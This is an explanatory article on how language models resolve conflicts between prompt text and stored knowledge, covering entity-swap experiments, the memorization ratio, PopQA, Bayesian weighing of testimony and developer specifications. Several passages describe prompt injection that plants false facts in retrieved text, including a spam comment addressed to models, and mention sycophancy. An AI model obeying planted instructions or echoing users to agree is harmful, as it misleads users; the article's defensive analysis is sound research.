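# When a prompt contradicts what a language model has learned

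## Two sources of answers and how a conflict between them is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answer to a factual question can come from facts it learned in training or from statements in the prompt, the text it receives before answering. Most of the time the two sources agree, or only one of them is relevant to the question. Researchers have studied the cases where they disagree as a separate topic since about 2021.

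*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) opens with the question of whom the United States fought in the First World War. The model receives a short passage about the American declaration of war on Germany in April 1917 and answers "Germany". The researchers then replace only "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage and ask again. The model still answers "Germany", which is historically correct but suggests that it relied on what it had learned in training rather than on the passage.

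A model's stored knowledge is what it can answer without help from the prompt. Most papers call it parametric knowledge or memory, because it sits in the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Models acquire most of it in pretraining, a long first stage in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers then train the model further to follow instructions and answer in the style they prefer. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model.

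The other source is the context, which is everything in the prompt, including instructions, documents, the user's assertions and earlier turns of the conversation. Developers often fill it by retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches relevant documents and puts them in the prompt for the model to answer from. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* that this doesn't change the model's parameters. A model that learned an outdated fact still has it when a retrieved document corrects it, so conflicts are unavoidable.

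In the Taiwan example, the altered sentence is a contrary premise, a statement in the context that contradicts the model's own answer. The stored answer is the one the model gives without the premise, here "Germany", and the stated answer is the one the premise supports, here "Taiwan". Models also learn wrong facts, so the stored answer can be false and the contrary premise may be correct. The premise can also be hypothetical, as when a user asks the model to suppose that the war was with Taiwan and to reason from there.

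Researchers create conflicts in several ways. Longpre and colleagues used entity substitution, which replaces the answer's name in an existing passage with another name. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had a model write fluent new passages supporting the contrary answer, which they call counter-memory. Others add a single contradicting sentence. The resulting texts differ in coherence (how well the parts of a passage fit each other and the answer it supports) and plausibility (how believable the answer is given general knowledge). For example, a passage that names Taiwan as America's enemy in 1917 but then discusses the Kaiser is incoherent, and its answer would be implausible even if the rest of the passage were rewritten to match.

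People want two things from a model in this situation. Faithfulness to context means answering as the supplied text implies, even when stored knowledge disagrees. Resistance to misinformation means keeping a correct stored answer when the supplied text is false. The answer "Germany" is resistant to misinformation but not faithful to context.

### Three kinds of conflict

The Taiwan case is a context-memory conflict, in which the context supports one answer and the model's stored knowledge supports another. Xu and colleagues distinguish this from two other types. In an inter-context conflict, parts of the context contradict each other, as when a search returns an old page and a new one with different population figures for the same town. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's parameters hold inconsistent information, which shows up when the model answers the same question differently after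 its wording changes. They trace intra-memory conflict to inaccurate or contradictory training text, randomness in how models choose words, and techniques that edit single facts in a trained model and leave the rest of its knowledge inconsistent with the edit.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) found only two notable earlier studies of intra-memory conflict but plenty of work on context-memory conflict. Part of the reason is probably that experimenters can rewrite a context at will but don't have the same control over intra-memory conflict.

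In practice the kinds of conflict overlap. If a model has learned conflicting answers to a question, the context has no single stored answer to contradict, and the passage may not be what makes the model switch from one answer to another. The keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes how Augenstein's group measures this instability with semantic entropy. They sample many answers to one question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute how widely the answers are spread over the groups. The entropy is zero if ten samples all mean "Paris", and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if the samples split evenly between two cities.

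### Finding out what a model knows

Every conflict experiment must first establish the model's stored answer. The simplest way is to ask the question with nothing else in the prompt, which researchers call closed-book prompting. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked each of five models 450 questions this way, then repeated the questions with a contradicting sentence in front.

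A single reply is weak evidence, though, because the answer may change with the wording of the prompt or the rule for choosing words. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) therefore asked each question with ten different prompts, each opening with four sample questions and answers, and sorted facts by how reliably the model answered correctly. A fact is HighlyKnown if the model's top choice is right every time and MaybeKnown if it is right some of the time. It is WeaklyKnown if the right answer appears only when the model samples from its less likely replies, and Unknown if it never appears. Later work sometimes simplifies the scheme. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), for example, drops the WeaklyKnown category.

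Another approach is to name a candidate answer and ask the model whether it is correct. However, models tend to agree with whatever the user appears to believe, a habit called sycophancy. To guard against this, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, counted an answer as the model's belief only if the model accepted it under every wording of the prompt and rejected the rival answers. They treat the answers that pass as a lower bound on what the model believes. Out of nearly 13,700 questions, 6,217 remained for Qwen2.5-7B and 177 for OLMo2-7B. Each model was therefore tested on a different set of questions, and OLMo2-7B only on the few it answered consistently.

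Xie and colleagues asked the model for an answer and for the background that supported it. They discarded replies of "unknown" but kept wrong answers, reasoning that these are in the parameters just as right ones are. A separate program checked that the background supported the answer. Then they gave the model its own text as evidence, asked the question again and dropped every case in which the answer changed. On one of their two question sets, the answer changed for 2.3% of questions with Llama2-70B and 16.6% with Vicuna-33B. This rate is a simple and fairly informative measure of how easily a model's answer can change, even after the model has explained it at length.

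All these methods are based on what a model writes, but Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking answers. They collect plausible right and wrong answers to a question, score each one, and pair every right answer with every wrong one. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher, averaged over different wordings of the question. In their experiments they used only one wording, to save computation. With two acceptable spellings of the right answer and three wrong answers there are six pairs, and a model that orders five of them correctly scores 5/6.

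The score can be the probability the model assigns to the answer, or the output of a small classifier the researchers train on the model's internal states. They used the classifier on about 1,700 questions and found that in 9% of them the right answer scored higher than every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Researchers using a closed-book test would record such a fact as unknown to the model. It is unclear how much this matters for conflict studies, since a fact the model never produces when asked may also have too little influence on its answer when a passage contradicts it.

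Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, check generated answers with a simplified form of ranking. They compare the probabilities of only two continuations, the stored answer and the one stated in the prompt, and record the more probable one. This avoids problems with rambling or truncated replies. It also always selects one of the two, even when the model assigns very little probability to either.

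It is important to check what a model has stored, because a model that never learned a fact can appear to have set it aside in favor of the context. If a passage names the wrong author for an obscure novel and the model repeats that name, the passage overrode nothing unless the model had an author stored. Fouilhé and colleagues tested for this by asking the same kinds of question with no contradiction in the prompt. Their smaller models almost never kept the stored answer about a book's author when the prompt contradicted it, which could be mistaken for consistently following the context. But all the GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, named the right author 0% of the time even without a contradiction. On national capitals and official languages, models of 1.4 billion parameters and above recalled at least 85% of the facts, so a contradiction there usually does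 conflict with a stored answer.

Longpre and colleagues applied a looser filter. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the original, unaltered passage in the prompt, which a model can do by copying from the passage. If the model had also seen a question in training, it had probably stored the answer as well, but for the other questions this is an assumption.

### The memorization ratio

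With the stored answer settled, the researcher adds the contrary premise, asks again and counts. Longpre and colleagues summarised the count in a figure that later papers, Xie's among them, adopted:

memorization ratio = stored answers ÷ (stored answers + stated answers)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly. When a premise contradicting the stored answer is added to each prompt, the model keeps the stored answer on 30, gives the answer stated in the prompt on 50 and gives something else on 20. The ratio of stored answers to stored and stated answers combined is 30/(30 + 50) = 37.5%, which leaves out the 20 other answers. A second model that keeps 3 stored answers, gives 5 stated ones and gives something else on the remaining 92 also scores 37.5%, though the contradiction has disrupted its answers far more. The two models differ in their context-following rate, the share of all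 conflict questions on which a model gives the stated answer, which is 50% for the first and 5% for the second.

Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the answers that the ratio leaves out, taken from experiments in which they had swapped in a name of the same type. In 19 cases the model had invented something that was not in the passage, and in 7 it had picked out an unrelated phrase from it. Another 8 were the stored or the stated answer in a form that the strict matching rule missed, such as "the astros" for the Houston Astros. The ratio therefore leaves out some confused answers and some that should have been counted as stored or stated.

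Jeripity Venkata handled the leftovers in four ways and compared the outcomes: leaving them out, treating them as a third category, counting them all as stored answers and counting them all as stated ones. In the example above, counting the 20 as stored answers raises the ratio to 50%, and counting them as stated answers lowers it to 30%. Papers tend to report this ratio to the decimal point, even though the choice of method can move it by 20 percentage points in this example. Leftovers can also be common. In one condition of that experiment, DeepSeek V3 gave neither answer 25.5% of the time, compared with between 0.7% and 5.9% for the other four models, so a ratio that ignores these replies covers noticeably less of DeepSeek's behaviour than of the others'.

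Some designs limit the possible answers in advance. Xie and colleagues turned each question into a multiple choice between the stored answer, the stated answer and "uncertain". Comparing the probabilities of two candidate answers makes a third answer impossible. Fouilhé and colleagues compared this method with free generation. The two methods agreed closely on how often models kept the stored answer (a correlation of about 0.98) but less well on how often they took the stated one (about 0.73), mainly because models writing freely sometimes give a third answer. Percentages from the two formats are therefore not directly comparable, especially for context-following.

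### PopQA and the measurement of popularity

Many of these experiments use PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built for *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They sampled facts from Wikidata, a database that records each fact as a subject, a relationship and an object, such as a film, "director" and a person's name. The facts cover 16 types of relationship, and the researchers wrote a question template by hand for each. The questions are short and have checkable answers, and their subjects range from the very famous to the almost unheard of.

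PopQA also gives each question a popularity value, the number of monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. This is a proxy for how often the subject is likely to have appeared in the model's training text. Counting mentions in that text directly would take massive computation or give noisy estimates, and the developers of several models do not release it. In the 450 PopQA questions that Jeripity Venkata used, monthly views ranged from 27 to 492,490, and the experiment split the questions into three equal tiers by page views.

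Page views are a rough proxy for how often a model has seen a fact, because they measure how much people read about a subject, whereas a model learns from what people write. They are also counted per subject, not per fact, so a politician's heavily viewed page gives little indication of how often the name of the politician's father appears in print. Fouilhé and colleagues instead use the frequency of the subject's name in a mixed collection of web, Wikipedia and news text, so a "popular" fact in their work is not quite the same as one in PopQA.

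Mallen and colleagues also point out that a model can get some questions right without having stored the fact. It may infer a nationality from a surname, or answer "red" to a question about colour because red is a common answer. A closed-book test counts such an answer as stored knowledge, so a conflict built on it is between the passage and a guess.

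## Which source ought to win

A memorization ratio measures how often a model kept its stored answer, but not how often it should have. Neither faithfulness to context nor resistance to misinformation is right in every case. The correct response depends on what the writer of the prompt meant by the contradicting sentence and, if the writer meant it as fact, on how reliable the writer is.

### Supposition, testimony and reporting

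A user might write, "Suppose Paris were in Italy. Which currency would Parisians have used in 1990?" The user doesn't believe this supposition or expect the model to believe it, but wants to know what follows from it. The answer is the lira, and pointing out that Paris is in France wouldn't help. Since the user offers no evidence for the model to weigh, it doesn't matter how plausible the supposition is. The supposition stops applying when the user moves on. If the next question is which country to fly to for a weekend at the Louvre, the answer is France.

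If a user or the writer of a web page asserts that the capital of France is Lyon, the claim is testimony. Testimony is evidence, and its strength depends on who gives it and how believable the claim was beforehand. The model should become somewhat more confident in Lyon, though Paris may still be far more likely.

If an attached article gives Lyon as the capital of France and the user asks which capital the article gives, the model should answer Lyon, however certain it is of Paris, because the question is about the article. Sun and colleagues include a similar task, in which the model has to copy a sentence out of a passage. In one of their examples, the correct reply is that the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, formed during a witch's dance party. A model may add that the article is wrong, and often should, but if it writes "Paris" without comment, it misleads the user about what the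 author wrote.

Many experimental prompts don't make clear whether the model should treat the text as a reading exercise or as testimony. Fouilhé and colleagues mostly use a template that names a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asks what that country's capital is. The template gives no speaker, date or instruction. The right answer is "London" if the prompt is a reading exercise and "Warsaw" if it is testimony from an unknown author. People would probably hesitate too, so it is hard to call a model gullible for answering "London" or disobedient for answering "Warsaw". Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by telling the model which task it has and scoring its answer accordingly.

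### Weighing testimony with Bayes' rule

For testimony there is a standard account of how far belief should move. Bayes' rule combines the prior, which is the probability of an answer before the testimony, with the chance that the source would give that answer if it were true:

P(answer is true, given the testimony) = P(testimony if the answer is true) × P(answer is true) ÷ P(testimony)

The last term is the overall chance of hearing this testimony, whether the answer is true or false.

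If a source is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 20 wrong answers, it gives any particular wrong answer with probability 0.1/20 = 0.005. Suppose it contradicts a famous fact, and the model initially gives a probability of 0.99 to its stored answer and 0.0005 to the source's answer. The chance that the source's answer is true and the source gives it is 0.0005 × 0.9 = 0.00045. The chance that the answer is false and the source gives it anyway is 0.9995 × 0.005, or about 0.005. The model's probability for the source's answer should therefore rise from 0.05% to 0.00045/(0.00045 + 0.005), or about 8%, while its probability for the stored answer should fall only to about 91%.

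For an obscure fact, the model might assign a probability of 0.3 to its stored answer and 0.02 to the stated one, with the rest spread over other candidates. The same two products are then 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 and 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0049. The probability of the stated answer rises from 2% to 0.018/(0.018 + 0.0049), or about 79%, and that of the stored answer falls from 30% to about 7%.

The source is 180 times as likely to name an answer if that answer is true as if it is false (0.9/0.005), so naming an answer multiplies its odds against the stored answer by 180. For the famous fact, the stored answer starts out 1,980 times as probable as the stated one and ends up 11 times as probable. For the obscure fact, the stored answer starts out 15 times as probable, but the stated answer ends up 12 times as probable as the stored one. With this source, a model should switch whenever the stated answer's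 prior is more than 1/180 of the stored answer's.

So it can be rational for a model to trust its memory on famous facts and the prompt on obscure ones, even when the source and wording are identical, which means no single rate of following the prompt is ideal for all questions. Many models keep to what they learned more often on popular facts, but that doesn't show they weigh evidence as the rule requires. A model that kept to well-learned facts however reliable the source would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, an experiment would have to vary the source's reliability as well as the fact's popularity.

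The prior on the stated answer, which reflects its plausibility, matters as much as the prior on the stored one. Sun and colleagues contrast the dance party with the claim that Mars's gravitational pull made the grooves. If a model believes that a boulder made them, both claims contradict that belief, but only the gravitational one has a high enough prior for ordinary testimony to make it a serious possibility.

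### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes the source's reliability is known. A model reading a web page usually has only rough clues to it, and small doubts can change the result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker wrote the passage and would have named this answer whatever the truth. The chance of seeing the stated answer when it is false then rises from 0.005 to about 0.055. On the obscure fact, belief in the stated answer falls from 79% to about 25%, close to the 23% for the stored answer.

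Errors also cluster on popular mistakes. People who get the capital of Australia wrong, for example, tend to say Sydney. If all of a source's errors on a question fall on one popular mistake, hearing that mistake from it is much weaker evidence, and in the obscure case would raise belief to only about 16%. Two independent sources that contradict the famous fact with the same answer should raise belief in that answer to about 94%, but two pages that copied the same press release should count as one source.

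A model's priors may also be miscalibrated. Suppose the answers it holds with 99% confidence are right only 80% of the time, with the remaining 20% spread evenly over the 20 rivals. The prior on the answer stated in the prompt should then have been 1%, and the same testimony raises it to about 65%. A model that trusted its own 99% would keep its stored answer and usually be wrong. This is a practical worry, since Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which stronger models were more confident in their own wrong answers than in the external text. A model's prior is also hard to measure, because the probability it assigns to a string of words reflects preferences about phrasing as well as confidence in the fact.

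The last difficulty is that a prior learned in training describes the world at the time of training. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football world champions. "Argentina" was correct from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, and a model that learned the answer in between may be very confident in it. This fact is as famous as any, but unlike the capital of France, it changes often. A sensible model would be less confident about an answer that can change every four years. If it gave Argentina 0.6 and Spain 0.05, one statement from the 90% source would put Spain at about 90%. Popularity is therefore an incomplete guide to when a model should resist the prompt, which should depend on how likely the stored answer is to be right today.

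### The case for following the supplied text

The most common reason for wanting a model to follow its context is that facts change, and a model that overrules the search results in its prompt defeats the purpose of fetching them. But retrieved documents aren't always newer than the training data. A search might return a 2019 page that names France as football world champions, and a model trained in 2024 that followed it would replace a correct answer with an outdated one. The model would do better to compare dates than to always defer to the documents.

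The case for trusting the prompt is stronger when it contains private documents. Suppose an employee asks how much parental leave the company gives, and the prompt includes the staff handbook. What the model learned about typical companies only allows a guess about this one, while the handbook sets the policy. But the handbook may also quote the legal minimum, and the company has no special authority on the law. If that figure is out of date and the model repeats it, the employee could miss out on some leave. The model would therefore have to defer to the handbook on some claims and not others, which is harder to train and test than a blanket rule.

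Novelists, game designers and teachers who set exercises need a model that will keep to a false premise, such as Paris being in Italy, and one that constantly corrected them would be useless. But readers can't always tell which details are invented. If a character in an otherwise realistic story takes a named drug at an invented dose, a reader may assume the dose is real. The model can write the scene as asked and then say that the dose is invented.

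Faithful answers are also easier to audit. A lawyer can open the contract and check the clause an answer relies on, but can't do the same with a model's weights. This check shows only that the answer matches the document. If the document is wrong, a citation makes the error look better supported than it is. Auditability seems to be a reason to show sources rather than to defer to them, since a model can cite a document accurately and still give a different answer.

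### The case for keeping the stored answer

If a model adopts whatever its search component fetches, anyone who edits a web page can change the answer for every user whose search returns that page. Fouilhé and colleagues want models to withstand false information in prompt injections, which are texts that an outsider plants in a model's input to steer it. Stored knowledge gives some protection, but mainly for facts the model knows well. An attacker spreading false information about a small company's finances would meet little resistance, because the model's prior would be weak.

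A model also can't always tell a forged correction from a genuine one by its content. To a model trained in 2025, the sentence about Spain winning the 2026 final would look the same whether a newspaper or a prankster wrote it, so if it rejected the prankster's version, it would reject the newspaper's too. Information about where a text came from would help more than resistance to correction, and stored knowledge could serve as a second check on facts that are both famous and stable.

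The argument from medical harm applies after Bayes' rule has given a probability, because whether to act on that probability depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a nurse asks for a dose and the passage gives a higher one than the model has stored. Assume that one of the two is right, and that an overdose is ten times as harmful as an underdose. Acting on the higher dose then makes sense only if the probability that it is right exceeds 10/11, about 91%. A probability of 79% would be enough to change the answer to a trivia question, but not to recommend the higher dose.

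However, regulators lower recommended doses and withdraw drugs, so a model that kept to an old recommendation would also do harm. If the passage gives the lower dose, then by the same arithmetic the model should follow it once the probability that it is correct exceeds 1/11, about 9%. High stakes are therefore a reason to prefer the safer option, whichever source it comes from, and to tell the nurse that the sources disagree, which takes one sentence.

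### What developers ask of their models

Some developers publish the behaviour they train for. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives documents, quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default, so a model should treat instructions inside them as information and not obey them. This rule doesn't settle how far a model should believe a document's factual claims, but one of the examples involves such a claim. A developer asks the model whether a comment is spam, and the comment contains a sentence telling language models that the comment is definitely not spam. OpenAI still wants the model to answer "yes".

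For claims by users, OpenAI's rule is that the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't vary with how the user phrases it. The model may acknowledge the user's view but shouldn't change its position merely to agree. OpenAI's rule is compatible with Bayes' rule if the model changes its answer only because the user has supplied evidence. It shouldn't extend to things that users are well placed to know, such as their own job or their company's policy.

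OpenAI illustrates outdated knowledge with a question about Paraguay's population. In the good example, the model searches the web and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025. In the bad one, it presents the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 as current. OpenAI reasonably objects that the model's knowledge is probably out of date. But a rise of 14% in under three years is much too fast to be ordinary population growth, so the two figures presumably rest on different methods. The newer figure isn't necessarily more accurate, and a careful reply would mention both. OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When the prompt and the model's knowledge conflict, this ranking favours committing to an answer if the evidence is lopsided and hedging if it is close.

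*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what Anthropic wants from its Claude models, comes closer to the Bayesian picture because it asks Claude to judge documents and search results by their reliability. Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. Claude's confidence should also follow the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official bodies.

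Both companies allow suppositions and fiction. OpenAI lets a model invent government statistics for a satirical article because the user doesn't expect them to be true. Askell and colleagues apply their honesty rules only to sincere assertions, which Claude puts forward as its own view, and not to performative ones, which both Claude and the user know don't express that view. They also let Claude answer within a framework that is clear from the context, for example by explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, but they ask for more care with alternative medicine, where a wrong belief can injure someone.

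The two documents differ more over false statements that a developer has ordered. OpenAI's rule against misleading people is a default that a developer can override with an explicit instruction, although OpenAI warns that using the output to mislead others may break its usage policies. Askell and colleagues don't let businesses that build on Claude instruct it to give users false information that could deceive them. If a developer put a false fact in the prompt and ordered the model to repeat it, only OpenAI's document would allow the model to comply.

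Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. Neither document gives a procedure for the basic case, in which a retrieved page flatly contradicts something the model knows. Askell and colleagues say Anthropic might issue more specific guidance on several subjects, including how to weigh search results of differing reliability. OpenAI revised its document on 18 August 2026, and according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the changes clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

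## Passages in which the answer has been swapped

Only experiments can show whether a model handles a conflict the way its developer wants. Later studies most often start from the experiment behind the Taiwan example, which Longpre and colleagues ran in 2021 on systems quite unlike today's assistants. In each system, a retriever searched Wikipedia for passages about the question, and a reader, a separate language model, wrote a short answer from the question and a passage.

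The main reader was T5, a Google model that comes in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it (continued its training on one narrow task) with questions from either Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with matching Wikipedia passages, or NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. The readers were not instruction-following models, and they had just trained on thousands of questions much like those in the test. The results therefore describe small, specialised models from that time, and they apply to later models only where someone has repeated the test.

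### How the swap works

Software keeps only the questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, then replaces every mention of the answer in the passage. A poster by Longpre and colleagues shows a later sentence of the war passage opening with "Taiwan" instead of "Germany". Because the old answer no longer appears in the text, a model that gives it can't have copied it from there.

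For the test, the researchers bypassed the retriever and gave the reader a passage they knew contained the answer. As with the Taiwan question, the reader had to answer correctly from the unaltered passage before answering again from the altered one.

They chose the new name in four ways. The table shows each one applied to the question of whom you meet at the gates of heaven, which Saint Peter guards in the original passage.

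| Swap | Source of the new name | Saint Peter becomes | Fluent | People find the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-type | Random answer of the same type from the same question set | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type | Random answer of a different type | the United Nations | 16% | not measured |
| Popularity | Wikidata entry of the same type, within a chosen range of page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
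| Alias | Another name for the same person or thing | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| None | | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |

For the last two columns, the researchers graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind themselves. For fluency, they judged only whether the new name fit the sentence grammatically, so a sentence in which Mary Quant, a British fashion designer, guards the gates of heaven would pass. For the final column, they read the question and the altered passage, marked the answer, and counted how often they had marked the new name. They marked it in 82% of the same-type swaps, so a model that read as well as they did would also fall well short of 100%.

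The alias swap is a control. "Simon Peter" doesn't contradict "Saint Peter", so either name counts as right and a good reader should never give a third answer. The readers still did so at least 15% of the time, partly because the matching rule was strict. Of 40 such answers that the researchers inspected, 16 were the original answer in another form. After correcting for this, about 9% of answers still went wrong because of a harmless change of name.

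### How often the readers kept the old answer

With the same-type swap, the reader trained on Natural Questions gave the stated answer in at most about half of cases and the stored answer in up to 20%. The reader trained on NewsQA gave the stored answer in up to 75% of cases.

These figures depended heavily on how close the test questions were to the training questions. The memorization ratio for the Natural Questions reader was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occur in the training set, 1.5% on new questions whose answers do not, and 9.3% on NewsQA.

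The gap between 27.1% and 1.5% suggests that most of the "stored knowledge" in this experiment was answers that T5 had learned during fine-tuning. The researchers never tested T5 without a passage, however, so part of the gap may only mean that it often had no stored answer to an unfamiliar question.

Some answers matched neither what the model had learned nor the answer swapped into the passage. In the sample of 40, besides the inventions and mismatched spellings, five were other correct answers that the swap had left in the passage. In one passage, a woman named Abby graduated from "Canberra", which had replaced Louisiana State, and then took a master's degree at Georgia State. Asked where Abby went to college, the reader model reasonably answered Georgia State. With the type swap, outright inventions rose from 47.5% of the sample to 65%. Longpre and colleagues take this to mean that reader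 models can detect implausible answers and invent others instead.

The readers' confidence gave some warning of a conflict. The reader was more confident in its answer when given the original passage than when given the altered one in 74% of cases on the training questions and 64% on unfamiliar questions. A developer could therefore have the system decline to answer when confidence falls below some threshold. The researchers point out that this replaces wrong answers with missing ones and doesn't make the reader use the passage.

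### What raised and lowered the ratio

Model size had a large effect. On training and overlapping questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for the T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for the one with 11 billion, with no sign of levelling off. Larger models may favour stored answers more strongly, but they also store more answers, and without a closed-book test we can't tell how much each contributed to the rise. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the effect of size varied between model families, so the trend isn't a general law.

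The researchers also trained separate readers on the passage that the retriever ranked first or on a lower-ranked one, which was less likely to contain the answer. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the higher the ratio. This makes sense, because a reader whose training passage lacks the answer can only get the question right by remembering the answer, so the training rewards ignoring the passage. Training on passages that always contained the answer lowered the ratio, but people have to label such passages by hand, which is expensive.

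Extractive readers almost never went back to the old answer, because they can only select a stretch of the passage and the swap had removed the old answer from it. The researchers' extractive reader, built on RoBERTa, still went wrong on at least 15% of the questions it had answered correctly before the swap, and on 27% of those from NewsQA. In a sample of 40 such errors, 26 were unrelated phrases from the passage. The reader therefore didn't follow the altered text reliably, even though it couldn't answer from memory.

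For the popularity swap, the researchers sorted the people in Wikidata into five equal groups by page views and drew one replacement from each group for every question about a person. The better known the replacement, the more often the reader gave it, at least on training and overlapping questions. With obscure replacements, it more often gave the stored answer or something else. Popularity here means the fame of the replacement, whereas in PopQA it means the popularity of the question's subject. Favoring famous names is hard to justify as a way of weighing evidence, since John Wayne is no more likely than an obscure actor to be the right answer to a question about who guards the gates of heaven.

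The type swap produced the highest ratios, particularly when the original answer was a date or a number. When the swap replaced a number with a word, the reader gave the stored answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in training. Keeping the stored answer is sensible here, because "the United Nations" can't answer a question that asks for a year. The researchers suggest that such readers may be partly robust to attackers who plant obviously false answers. But on unfamiliar questions the ratio was low for every combination of types, so the protection covered only facts close to the reader's training.

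### Training the reader on swapped passages

As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues proposed training the reader on swapped passages. They took the retrieved passages that contained the answer, replaced it with another name of the same type, and added these passages to the training set with the new name as the correct answer. This enlarged the set by about 25%.

The memorization ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions, from 27.1% to 1.9% on overlapping ones, and from 9.3% to 0.6% on NewsQA. Accuracy on unaltered questions rose from 32.9% to 40.0% for those with unfamiliar answers, from 21.4% to 25.8% on NewsQA, and from 62.7% to 64.2% on overlapping questions. It fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions, presumably because the reader recited fewer memorised answers.

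The gain on unfamiliar questions is the best evidence that the readers had been underusing their passages, because it appears on unaltered text. The experiment doesn't measure the downside of retraining. Its scoring always treats the passage's answer as correct, so a reader that repeated every falsehood in its passages would get a perfect score. The researchers didn't report whether the retrained reader still resisted passages in which a year had been replaced with "the United Nations". *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) continues the approach with a ready-made collection of swapped passages for training models to follow their context, though its creators haven't yet trained a model on it.

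### Readers that see many passages

The 2021 readers trained with one passage per question, but the strongest systems of the time used many. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) repeated the same-type swap on such a system, Fusion-in-Decoder. Its 770-million-parameter T5 processes the question with each passage separately, then draws on all the results while writing its answer. The researchers trained versions on 1 to 100 passages per question and tested them with the answer swapped in every passage. Besides Natural Questions, they used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

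| Passages per question | Natural Questions: answer among the passages | Natural Questions: memorization ratio | TriviaQA: answer among the passages | TriviaQA: memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% | 67.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 4.8% | 81.7% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 2.0% | 85.7% | 14.5% |
| 50 | 86.8% | 2.1% | 87.2% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 3.6% | 87.9% | 8.5% |

Most of the effect came from training. A reader trained on 100 passages but tested with only one had a ratio of 1.5% on Natural Questions and 13.3% on TriviaQA, far below the readers trained on one. This fits the earlier finding about retrieval, because with 100 passages the answer is nearly always there to copy, so the reader learns to copy it. The number of passages doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies, though. Chen and colleagues' single-passage reader had a ratio of 14.1%, about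 half the 27% they quote from the earlier work, and they used a different version of Natural Questions.

The ratio also leaves out the many items here on which the reader gave neither the stored answer nor the stated one. With 100 passages, it gave the stored answer on 2.4% of Natural Questions items, the stated answer on 64.5%, and neither on about a third.

A model can have a low ratio without reading carefully. In another test, the researchers edited the sentences containing the answer so that they no longer supported it. For a question about when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, the passage might now read that the 1995 Bills "did not win" it. Even when every relevant sentence had been edited, the 100-passage reader still gave the old answer 71% of the time. It hardly ever gave that answer when the name no longer appeared in the passages, so it was probably copying a likely-looking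 name or date without using what the sentence said about it.

When the researchers swapped the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it, the reader gave the stored answer on 52% of Natural Questions items and the new answer on 25%. On TriviaQA the figures were 59% and 15%. The researchers conclude that the reader uses stored knowledge to choose between conflicting passages. However, the comparison was uneven, because the unaltered passages made sense as a whole and the swapped ones often didn't. To reduce this difference, they tried new answers that would be right under another reading of the question, but the stored answer's share barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.1%. These new answers were more believable, but the text around them was still about the stored answer.

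### The swap on a model without fine-tuning

*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) applied the same-type swap to GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model, which learned the task from examples in its prompt. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-3 answered correctly without a passage. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 gave the passage's answer 85.4% of the time and its stored answer 4.5%.

The prompt partly explains this apparently complete reversal of the 2021 result. It contained 16 worked examples, each with a swapped passage and the new name as the correct reply. These examples showed GPT-3 the same behavior that the remedy had trained T5 to produce.

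The comparison with T5 also needs correcting. The GPT-3 paper lists the 2021 T5 reader as giving the stored answer 20% of the time, the stated one 33% and something else 47%. Those numbers imply a memorization ratio of 38%, but the 2021 paper reports no matching ratio for the Natural Questions reader. If the last two figures are reversed, the ratio is 30%, close to the published 29.5%. Chen and colleagues also give 47% as the share of stated answers. So T5 probably followed the passage nearly half the time rather than a third, and the gap between it and GPT-3 is smaller than in the table.

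### Clues that the swap leaves behind

The design's strength is that the two passages differ only in the name. If a reader's answer changes between them, the name is the cause. If the reader still gives the old answer, that answer came from outside the passage's wording. Software can also generate thousands of such pairs, which makes the method good for comparisons, such as between readers trained on better and worse passages.

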